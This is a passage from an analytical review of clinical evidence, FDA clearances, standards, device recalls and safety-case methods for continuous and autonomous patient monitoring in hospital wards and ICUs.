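Only the difference in oxygen saturation was statistically significant. The medians differ by 33 minutes, or 32%, but the reduction was 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%) in the main analysis, which adjusts for differences between patients. That analysis also adjusts for death and transfer to intensive care. Both happen after monitoring starts, and monitoring may affect both, so adjusting for them could bias the result in either direction.

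It is unclear how the alerts reduced the time with low oxygen, since about the same share of patients in each group received extra oxygen. Khanna and colleagues suspect that nurses woke patients, repositioned them or encouraged them to breathe deeply. The team had planned to analyse what nurses did at the bedside, but the records were too poor. Some alerts may also have led nurses to reattach loose sensors, which would reduce the recorded time with low oxygen without changing the patient's oxygen level. The team did not collect data on signal quality, so the trial can't rule this out.

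The blood pressure result is weak evidence about whether monitoring can prevent low pressure, because low pressure was rare. Also, nobody outside the company had validated the device's blood pressure readings.

Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that 30 fewer minutes of low oxygen over two days may not matter to patients, and call for larger trials. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's press release, *Continuous wearable monitoring reduces time with low oxygen after surgery, study finds* (2026), quotes Khanna calling the technology "ready for broader adoption". The release also says that the primary analysis included nearly 3,700 patients, but the actual number was 798.

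Deaths and transfers to intensive care were less common with the alerts on, but there were too few of either to draw a conclusion. A trial would need about 6,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 1.8% to 1.2%.

### Why earlier comparisons found a much larger benefit

Before the trial, researchers at the same hospital had compared surgical patients from 2018 and 2019 with and without continuous monitoring. *Impact of continuous and wireless monitoring of vital signs on clinical outcomes* (Rowland, Motamedi and colleagues, 2023) used propensity matching, which compares patients who had a similar probability of getting the monitor, as estimated from characteristics in their records. The odds of death or transfer to intensive care were 3.42 times as high with intermittent monitoring as with continuous monitoring (95% confidence interval 3.19 to 3.67).

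That figure needs caution. The journal published a correction in 2024, and the team's next paper describes the same result as nearly a doubling of the odds. The original confidence interval also looks too narrow. With groups of 7,955 and 12,345 patients, an interval that narrow would require about 16% of the continuously monitored patients and 39% of the others to have died or gone to intensive care, which are very high rates for surgical wards.

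The later paper, *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (Rowland, Saha and colleagues, 2025), covers medical patients, who had no surgery during their stay. It matched 1,329 patients monitored continuously to 1,854 monitored intermittently. The odds of death or transfer were 2.79 times as high in the intermittent group. Most of the difference came from transfers, which involved 1.9% of the continuous group and 5.7% of the intermittent group. Deaths were too few for a clear result, with 5 in the continuous group and 17 in the intermittent group.

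Matching can only balance recorded characteristics, and the team could not match patients by the diagnosis that brought them to hospital. Beds were assigned by availability, which should have limited the differences between wards, but the researchers acknowledge that the patients with intermittent monitoring may have been sicker to begin with.

The group definitions may also have favoured the monitor. Patients counted as continuously monitored only if they had at least 12 hours of monitoring, which excluded anyone transferred to intensive care sooner. The paper gives no such minimum for the comparison group. Suppose two wards each admit 100 patients and send five to intensive care, two of them within the first 12 hours. The monitored group would then have three transfers among 98 patients, and the comparison group five among 100. The odds of transfer would appear 1.67 times as high without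 the monitor, even though the two wards had identical results.

Staff also decide who is transferred to intensive care, so transfers don't directly measure patients' condition. A ward with continuous monitoring may keep a patient whom another ward would transfer only so that their vital signs could be watched. That would save an ICU bed without the patient being any healthier. Calls to the emergency team were about equally common in the two groups, which is consistent with both this explanation and the researchers' view that staff treated problems earlier.

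The randomised trial only partly conflicts with the matched studies. Expressed the same way round as their results, its risk of transfer to intensive care was 1.45 times as high without alerts as with them, with a confidence interval from about 0.85 to 2.4. That interval excludes a threefold risk, but it includes both the "nearly double" risk in the later account of the surgical study and no effect. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt the largest estimates, but it is too small to show that the monitor makes no difference.

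### Other ward trials

*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* (Posthuma, Breteler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch trial that set out to measure whether patients had a new disability three months after surgery. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with usual care and the wards switch to the new system one after another. The system was an adhesive patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes and alerted a nurse when a value stayed outside its limits for more than 14 minutes.

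The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the trial after it had enrolled 57% of the planned patients. New disability, which included death, affected 39.1% of monitored patients and 43.7% of the others. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 13 percentage points lower with the patch to 4 points higher. This interval understates the uncertainty, because all the monitored patients came from one of the two hospitals. The outcome was also missing for 27% of the monitored patients and 16% of the others. Posthuma and colleagues present the results as descriptive only.

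Dong and Yang report that in a Danish trial of 400 patients, continuous monitoring did not significantly reduce the main outcome, the total time patients spent with severely abnormal vital signs. It did reduce the time with oxygen saturation below 88%, by an average of 47 minutes a day according to Khanna and colleagues. Low oxygen is therefore the only problem that improved in both the Danish and the Wake Forest trials. Nurses can often correct it without waiting for a doctor.

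A London trial, WARD-AMS, directly measures the delay between deterioration and response. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to fit 200 surgical patients with wireless sensors and show staff the data and alarms for half of them. The delay is measured from when the sensors first detect a serious abnormality until staff acknowledge an alarm, call an emergency team, order certain urgent treatments or move the patient to a higher level of care. The team finished recruiting by December 2025 and expected to submit its results by mid-2026, but no published results had been found by early December 2026.

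The choice of outcome will make those results hard to interpret. Acknowledging an alarm counts as a response and is very quick, but only staff who receive alarms can do it. The trial could therefore show a much faster response even if no patient got treatment any sooner. The times to antibiotics, fluids and oxygen, which the team will also report, are a better test. But the researchers expect only about 30 patients to have a qualifying abnormality, so these comparisons will be imprecise.

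### Where the benefit gets lost

Continuous monitoring finds more abnormal vital signs than routine observations do. In one study that Dong and Yang describe, 98% of patients had an oxygen saturation below 92% at some point after abdominal surgery, but routine observations found this in only 16%. Because nearly every patient had a low reading, such readings do little to identify the few who need help.

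Many of these abnormalities may also be harmless. Aagaard and colleagues describe two Danish studies that looked for a link between abnormal vital signs and later serious complications. The number and total duration of abnormalities had no statistically significant link with complications, except for slow breathing in medical patients. Longer periods of low oxygen were linked to later heart damage, so some abnormalities do seem to matter, but shortening harmless ones would improve the monitoring data without helping the patient.

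Staff also have to act on the alerts. In the Danish trial of 400 patients, 28% of the cases in the monitored group had no record of a nurse acknowledging or responding to an alert, though some nurses may have responded without writing it down. In another study, reviewers judged 94 alerts for abnormal vital signs and classified 33 as true and 41 as false, but could not classify the other 20. With an algorithm tested on stored data, staff would have had to check 152 warnings to find one true event.

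A sensor can detect most deteriorations but improve few outcomes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and the sensor detects 80 of them. If staff respond to 72% of those alerts, they reach about 58 patients. If they already knew about half of these, the alerts bring earlier treatment to 29. If earlier treatment changes the outcome for one in five, about six patients benefit. The sensor's sensitivity is 80%, but a trial would need to detect a difference of about six per 100 deteriorating patients, and a smaller difference once it included patients who never deteriorated.

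The largest improvements in Dong and Yang's review come from studies that compared wards before and after they adopted monitoring. In one, complications fell from 22% to 5.9%. But that hospital also trained its staff, coached them daily and provided support around the clock at the start. That help may explain the drop, so a hospital that bought only the sensors might see much less benefit.

### What carries over to intensive care

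The size of the benefit on a ward doesn't carry over to an ICU because ICU patients already have continuous oxygen monitoring with an alarm. A wearable can add more where ICU staff still check patients by hand.

In a randomised ICU trial by Pickham and colleagues, fewer patients developed pressure injuries when nurses used the LEAF wearable turning sensor. The system had two advantages that most monitoring lacks: it showed nurses how long a patient had been in one position, which they could not otherwise easily see, and they knew exactly what to do when it flagged someone.

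The nearest equivalent for cameras is the Mayo Clinic's planned trial of a delirium score in 30 patients, which mainly tests whether people find the score usable. There may be other ICU trials of wearables or cameras, but the reviews by Dong and Yang and by Aagaard and colleagues would not include them because both excluded intensive care.

The Wake Forest design would work well in an ICU. Every patient could wear the sensor, with its output hidden from staff in alternate months, so both groups would have the same measurements. The trial would need a better record of what nurses did after each alert, and far more patients if it aimed to reduce deaths. At the 11.6% mortality in Scotland's audit, detecting a fall of a third would take about 900 patients in each group, and a more realistic fall of a tenth would take about 11,400.

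### CONCERN: a warning based on nurses' worry

The strongest evidence that a warning system can save lives comes from CONCERN, which uses no new sensors. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take extra measurements and write more comments, often before the vital signs clearly change. The software detects these patterns in the records and every hour estimates the patient's risk of deteriorating over the next 24 hours. Everyone on the care team sees the result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, without an audible alarm.

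*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals, including 21 ICUs, to show the icon or not. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025.

| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
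|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |

The paper says that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its own ratio of 0.914 means 8.6%. There was no significant difference in cardiac arrests.

According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, 0.55% of patients died in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in usual-care units, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. This comparison probably overstates CONCERN's benefit slightly, because 12 of the usual-care units were ICUs, where more patients die, compared with nine of the units with the icon. The adjusted ratio accounts for intensive care. Applied to the usual-care death rate, it gives a benefit that would still be impressive for a coloured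 icon, about one fewer death for every 300 patients.

In the CONCERN trial, Rossetti and colleagues counted only the first event in each stay, so a patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN led to more transfers, so it could have reduced the death count partly because more deaths were counted as transfers.

This probably can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 counted deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths. Counting every death, regardless of what came before it, would settle the matter much more simply.

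More transfers may help patients by getting them to intensive care while treatment can still work. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises a later analysis of 54 patients with sepsis whose score changed before an unplanned transfer. Those who moved sooner after the score rose were less likely to die, and everyone who moved more than 36 hours afterwards died. Other differences between so few patients could explain this, but it fits the idea that a warning helps only if someone acts on it. The number of transfers is a poor measure of success, because fewer transfers counted as a benefit of monitoring in the matched studies at Wake Forest, while more transfers may be how CONCERN helped patients.

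#### If software takes over the checks

CONCERN depends on nurses deciding when to check a patient, and continuous monitoring could change those decisions. A nurse might normally record vital signs four times in a 12-hour shift, but nine times for a patient who seems unwell. If wearables send readings to the record every 15 minutes, both patients will have 48 sets, and the software can no longer use the number of measurements to identify which patient worried the nurse.

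The nurse's comments would still provide some of the signal, but they might become rarer too. On COVID-19 wards, nurses who could see live wearable data waited longer between sets of observations. With fewer visits to the bedside, they would have fewer chances to notice that a patient looked pale or was slower to answer. CONCERN might then show green while the patient was getting worse, because nobody had been worried enough to write anything.

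The developers trained CONCERN on hospital stays from 2015 to 2019, so it learned from the charting habits of that period. A hospital that adds automatic monitoring would need to retest the model, and perhaps retrain it using only the entries that nurses chose to make. The Columbia team argues that AI should strengthen nurses' surveillance and spare them low-value data entry. That aim is sensible, but the model may rely on some of the entries that look like low-value work.

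#### Alerts that may have done harm

A warning can also make things worse. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues reported a trial in the *BMJ* of 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in six US hospitals. The electronic record showed doctors an alert for half of the patients. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, so the alerts made no overall difference.

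In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These hospitals supplied only 765 of the patients, and a difference in one subgroup can arise by chance. But doctors may respond to an alert by giving fluid or stopping a drug, and either can harm some patients. The condition the alerts identified also has few specific treatments, so detecting it earlier was less useful. An average across hospitals can hide harm in some of them, so each hospital has good reason to check its own results after it turns a system on.

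### ACTiVE: a ventilator that adjusts itself

A closed-loop system acts without waiting for anyone to respond. The ACTiVE trial tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, ventilator software that works in a continuous cycle, in seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The results appeared in *JAMA* as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026).

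1. It measures the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath and reads oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter.
2. If carbon dioxide is too high, it moves more air each minute, and calculates the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work.
3. If oxygen is too low, it raises the share of oxygen in the air or the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths.
4. When the patient starts to breathe unaided, it gradually reduces its support, and restores it if the patient gets into difficulty.

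Staff choose the target ranges to suit the patient's condition and can override the settings at any time. In the comparison group, staff adjusted the ventilator themselves, following a detailed protocol.

The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days alive and off the ventilator during the first 28. A patient who survives and comes off the ventilator for good after eight days has 20 ventilator-free days, and a patient who dies has none. The additional figures in the table come from *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive care trials.

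| Outcome | Closed loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Time on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Severe low oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment, such as lying face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closed loop did keep patients in better ventilation ranges more of the time, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that analysis, and they may not represent the rest.

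Better ventilation did not lead to better outcomes, possibly because the comparison group had very good care from teams with a special interest in ventilation, which left little for the software to improve. Another reason may be the mix of patients. About a quarter were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest and another quarter because of a neurological problem, and for many of them survival probably depended more on the brain than on the ventilator settings. The software might do more for patients with severe lung disease or in hospitals with fewer experienced staff, but the trial did not test it in such hospitals.

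The result still matters for autonomous monitoring because the closed loop removed the gap between detection and response, yet faster and more consistent adjustment did not get patients off the ventilator sooner. Patients spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in the assigned mode, so there was ample time for the software to adjust the ventilator.

The best argument for such a system may be that it saves staff time without making patients worse off. The trial does not establish that the system is safe, although The Bottom Line says it does. The confidence interval for the risk of death runs from 14% lower to 25% higher with the closed loop, and a hospital would not accept a 25% increase to save time. The Bottom Line also calls for research on workload.

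The trial also excluded some patients for whom the loop might be least reliable, including those with conditions known to make pulse oximetry inaccurate. It did not exclude people with darker skin, in whom an oximeter can read too high with no sign of a fault. If the reading is four points too high and the target is 92% to 96%, the software will hold the true saturation at 88% to 92% and record the patient as within range.

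Rare faults are even harder to detect in a trial of this size. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 55% chance that it would harm none of the 602 patients in the closed-loop group.

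## Approval files, standards and reports after sale

Makers seldom need a trial of patient outcomes to sell a monitor in the United States. Most monitors reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. Laboratory tests and small accuracy studies are often enough to show this.

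The FDA publishes a summary of each file. The summary is good evidence of what the maker tested and what the device is for, but much weaker evidence that patients benefit. The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device.

### A cleared prediction model

CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, does roughly what the Bern model did, but on live data instead of stored records. It uses data from the health record and the monitors to warn staff when a patient is likely to become unstable within eight hours and need drugs to support the circulation. A second model labels patients at low risk.

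The FDA first authorised CLEWICU in May 2020, for emergency use during the pandemic. A month later, FDA (2020) allowed CLEW to change two tables of results to reflect corrections to its validation testing. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) reported a PPV of 4.7% for a respiratory failure model, which means about one warning in 21 was correct. The current version of CLEWICU does not include that model.

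The FDA (2024) cleared the current version of CLEWICU in January 2024, with an earlier version as the predicate. CLEW had cut the number of inputs from 80 to 50 and retrained the models, so it had to show that they still met the original targets. It replayed stored records from two health systems in time order, so that the models never received future data.

| Measure | Target | UMass (6,534 stays) | MIMIC-III (5,069 stays) |
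|---|---|---|---|
| Instability warning, sensitivity | 60% | 63% | 69% |
| Instability warning, PPV | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Low-risk label, sensitivity | 25% | 47% | 35.5% |
| Low-risk label, specificity | 90% | 90.5% | 90% |

The software missed about a third of the events and gave seven to nine false warnings for every true one. Its low-risk label may be the greater hazard, because the software also gave it to one in ten cases that were not low-risk (a specificity of 90%), which gives staff a reason to pay less attention to them.

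The same clearance extended CLEWICU from ICUs to other critical care areas, such as recovery units and the resuscitation area of an emergency department. CLEW gave no separate results for these areas, arguing instead that their staff have similar training and that the software is installed in the same way. But the patients differ, and events may be rarer among them. The UMass figures imply that about 1.5% of the cases tested were events. If events were half as common in a recovery unit, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 6%.

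CLEWICU's predictions are "for reference only", and staff must not base treatment decisions on them alone. CLEW's tests for this clearance involved only software and stored data, so they did not show whether staff would keep to that limit. The summary does not break down the patients by age, sex or ethnicity. The rules for this class of device, which Innolitics (2024) reproduces, require the labelling to include those details, so a hospital should ask for the labelling.

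### A cleared wearable

GE HealthCare's Portrait Mobile uses wireless sensors to measure oxygen saturation, pulse rate and breathing rate, and sounds an alarm if any of these crosses a set limit. The FDA cleared it in August 2023 for adults and for children aged three or over in healthcare facilities. Staff must not use it for life support or rely on it to detect that a patient has stopped breathing, so an ICU cannot depend on it for some of the most urgent emergencies.

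A device can be substantially equivalent to its predicate even if it is measurably worse at one of its tasks. The predicate for GE's sensor was a Masimo monitor that measures breathing rate from sound, with a stated accuracy of one breath a minute. GE's sensor measures breathing rate from the chest's electrical resistance and is accurate to within three breaths a minute. GE acknowledged the difference but argued that both devices were accurate enough for the intended use, and that its sensor matched ViSi Mobile, the wrist monitor in the Wake Forest trial.

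GE also smooths out brief changes in the trends on the central display, but not on the bedside unit. A nurse at the central station could miss a short dip that the bedside trend shows.

Most of the tests were bench tests of alarms, wireless links, batteries and cleaning. Fifteen clinical and 15 technical users tested usability. Two other studies measured accuracy in people. One tested the oximeter under the FDA's 2013 guidance, which requires few volunteers. The other checked breathing rate against exhaled carbon dioxide in ward patients who could eat, talk and walk, which is more realistic than testing volunteers who lie still. For these two studies, the summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the errors.

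Neither study examined whether the alarms led staff to treat anyone sooner. GE HealthCare (2023) nevertheless announced the clearance of a system "aiding early detection of patient deterioration". The system may aid early detection, but its clearance is not evidence that it does.

### Which software needs clearance

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, so hospitals can use it without FDA clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of that document, lists four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

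1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A pattern means repeated measurements, such as a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, whereas a single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information. In an FDA example very close to ICU monitoring, software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration is a device. Software that analyses video for signs of pain or delirium would probably fail the first condition too, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose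 as a medical image, even if the camera was there for another reason.

Software used for urgent decisions can be a medical device even if it uses no sensor data. The FDA considers that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the software's output, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm that uses only the patient's chart is therefore a device. CONCERN, which makes predictions for the next 24 hours, is probably a device for the same reason.

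The 2026 text is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

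The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January, removing some wording about urgent decisions from the discussion of the third condition. The correction changes little for ICU alerts, because the fourth condition still excludes them. National Law Review also concludes that software for time-critical decisions is more likely to count as a device. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

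### Changing a model after clearance

A maker that retrains a model normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for specified changes in advance, so changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact.

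CLEW's plan, which the FDA cleared along with the software, lets the company retrain its models on new data or for hospitals that record more or fewer kinds of data. CLEW can't use the plan to change the intended use, the screens or the criteria for raising a warning. Each new instability model must reach a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 10%, with the PPV target adjusted for how common events are. The test data must be independent of the training data and come from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no site supplying more than half of the data.

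These rules guard against a model that works at only one hospital, but a pooled result could still hide poor performance at some sites. If one site supplies half of the events and two others supply a quarter each, a model that detects 70% of events at the first site and 50% at each of the others has an overall sensitivity of 60%, which meets the target. CLEW's procedures also include validation at installation. A hospital should ask for that local result, because the pooled figure may not describe its patients.

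### Standards for alarms and closed loops

The international standards that GE says Portrait Mobile meets include IEC 60601-1-8, which covers how alarms should work. Under this standard, the maker ranks each alarm as high, medium or low priority, according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. Each priority has its own signals, such as a flashing red light for high and a flashing yellow light for medium. The device must show when someone has switched an alarm off, and must restore the previous settings after a brief power cut.

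The standard sets no maximum for false alarms, so a monitor could comply fully and still sound as often as the monitors in San Francisco.

IEC 60601-1-10 applies to devices that measure something in the patient and adjust treatment to keep it at a target. The manufacturer must specify how the control loop responds, including how quickly it reaches a new target and how far it overshoots, and test this over the expected range of patients and disturbances. If the loop can no longer work, for example after losing its sensor signal, the device must switch to a fallback mode. An insulin pump might return to a preset rate and alert the nurse.

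Drift in a glucose sensor is harder to handle than a lost signal, because the readings still look normal and nothing triggers the fallback. The maker has to anticipate drift and add a separate check, such as a regular blood sample.

### The rules in Europe and England

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes by risk. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that monitors vital signs belongs to class IIb, the second highest, if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. A closed-loop system that largely determines the patient's treatment belongs to class III, the highest. Makers must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting it after sale, but this does not always require a randomised trial. Many devices certified under the older rules can stay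 on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Makers must control the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Oversight includes helping staff remain aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

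England has two standards for clinical risk in health IT, in addition to medical device law. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

The second standard covers hazards that a maker can't assess alone. For example, the BioButton's risks would depend on whether nurses reviewed its alerts at night as well as in office hours, which only the hospital knows. Neither the CLEWICU summary nor the Portrait Mobile summary contains such an assessment.

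### Faults found after sale

In the US, a recall can mean a correction or a warning as well as the removal of a product. GE has issued several recalls for Portrait Mobile, and in each case hospitals could keep using it.

The most serious of these dates from July 2026. GE discovered during a software update at one facility that the system could discharge patients from monitoring, as Respiratory Therapy reports. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait* (2026), an update could also reset all alarm settings to the factory defaults, removing any tighter limits a nurse had set for a particular patient. GE had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 29 July, and told hospitals to arrange other monitoring before starting an update. The FDA attributes the problem to the device's design.

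The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Portrait Core Services CSSXB* (2025) describes an earlier fault that could make the central display lose patient monitoring after 425 days of continuous running. All the affected systems were too new to have run that long, and restarting them once a year prevented the problem. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait Core* (2026) covers a third fault, a security vulnerability in a later version of the software.

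None of these faults concerns sensor accuracy, so an accuracy study would not have found them. Testing before sale could have found them, but only if it had included updating the software with patients connected or simulating more than a year of continuous running.

Devices sometimes fail partly because of how people use them. In October 2025 Philips warned hospitals that its IntelliVue monitors might not sound an alarm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelliVue Patient Monitor MX750* (2025) lists 1,913,441 units and gives the cause as "use error". Philips asked hospitals to check their monitors' settings. For one model, it plans to add a confirmation step when a user turns alarms off indefinitely, which suggests that the design also contributed to the problem.

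Security faults can stay hidden for longer because the monitor appears to work normally. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (January 2025) warned that outsiders could take control of the Contec CMS8000 and that the monitor sent patient data out of the hospital when connected to the internet. The model had been on the market since around 2005, according to Englert, though the fault may be more recent.

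*Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how the agency found the hidden function. An outside researcher had reported a different vulnerability and some unusual network traffic, and CISA investigated the traffic while checking Contec's fix. SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings* notes that researchers at the security company Claroty judged the function to be insecure design rather than a backdoor. The risk to patients is much the same either way. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths.

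Contec's patch, released by July 2025, removed the monitor's networking. Staff can still read the vital signs at the bedside, but a central station or prediction model that relied on the data would receive nothing. The FDA also warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. Nurses can check one patient by hand when a sensor fails, but they would struggle to check a whole unit simultaneously.

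## Building a safety case for autonomous monitoring

A safety case has to deal with sensor errors, software faults and unanswered alerts in one argument about one system in one place.

### The parts of the argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a small example in which the claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context for the claim defines its terms. A design document identifies the pump, treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.

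The argument connects the claim to the evidence. Here it takes each hazard in turn: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The claim follows if the list is complete and the design controls each hazard well enough. Evidence, such as test results, supports the lowest level of the argument. A good safety case openly states the remaining doubt, which is anything that could still make the claim false.

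A claim in a safety case can be challenged in two ways. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the pump giving a double dose. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, without showing that the claim is false. For example, the small average error reported for MOSAIC may be correct and still not show that the system catches sudden falls in blood pressure. Most weaknesses in studies of ICU sensors are of this second kind.

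Hawkins also recommends keeping three kinds of argument apart. The risk argument covers how the design controls each hazard. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the testers' competence. Operational arguments cover how staff will use the system. When writers mix them, readers struggle to tell whether a particular hazard is under control.

### AMLAS: from hazard to requirement to test

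A safety case for autonomous monitoring might, for example, address the hazard that a patient's oxygen falls at night and nobody notices. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, covers the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into six stages.

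1. Scope: the team works out how the model could contribute to the hazard and gives it a duty in clinical terms, such as warning of a dangerous fall in time for a nurse to act.
2. Requirements: the team makes the duty measurable. The model must flag 99% of falls below 88% within one minute, including when the patient is moving or has dark skin.
3. Data: the team specifies which recordings it needs. These must include arterial blood samples, because a second pulse oximeter could share the first one's error.
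4. Learning: developers train several models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification: other people test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, with at least one test for every requirement.
6. Deployment: the team tests the model inside the real system, monitors whether its assumptions still hold, and plans what happens when they don't.

When a test fails, the team returns to an earlier stage, sometimes as far back as the requirements. The chain also shows which results are irrelevant. For example, a high AUC does not support the safety case if no requirement depends on it.

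The data stage of a safety case can reveal problems that a model's overall accuracy does not show. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also warn that models predicting deaths among ICU patients with COVID-19 are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand for beds.

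#### Why separate testers matter

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the highest numerical reward. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal on at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

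In the developers' 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. When a separate team then started it close to an obstacle, it reached the goal in only 57.6% of trials and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed both requirements. The average of 15.9 also does not show that every trial stayed within 20 steps. In an ICU, the equivalent test would use patients who are agitated or in shock, who make up a small part of a random sample.

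#### What AMLAS leaves to others

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. If clinicians forget a hazard, the model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

The method also offers little help with how people use the model's output. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) rates the method's treatment of human–AI interaction as "minimal". That is slightly harsh, since the guidance does tell teams to consider automation bias, but it doesn't explain how to analyse it. The paper's own analysis lists both over-reliance and unjustified distrust as hazards. One resulting rule is that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the system, but this can't be tested without a definition of "too heavily". A testable version might require 95% of nurses in a simulation to examine a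 patient who looks unwell when the software wrongly reports that all is well.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, from Imperial College London, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It learned from the Boston records in MIMIC-III through reinforcement learning, with a positive reward if a patient survived 90 days and a negative one if the patient died. Festor, Jia and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS to it in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022).

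There is no agreed best dose in sepsis, so the team started from doses that most doctors would consider dangerous. Experts defined four scenarios covering too much and too little of each treatment. Two use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Data points with this condition | Clinicians made the choice |
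|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Maximum vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | 661 | 356 (54%) |
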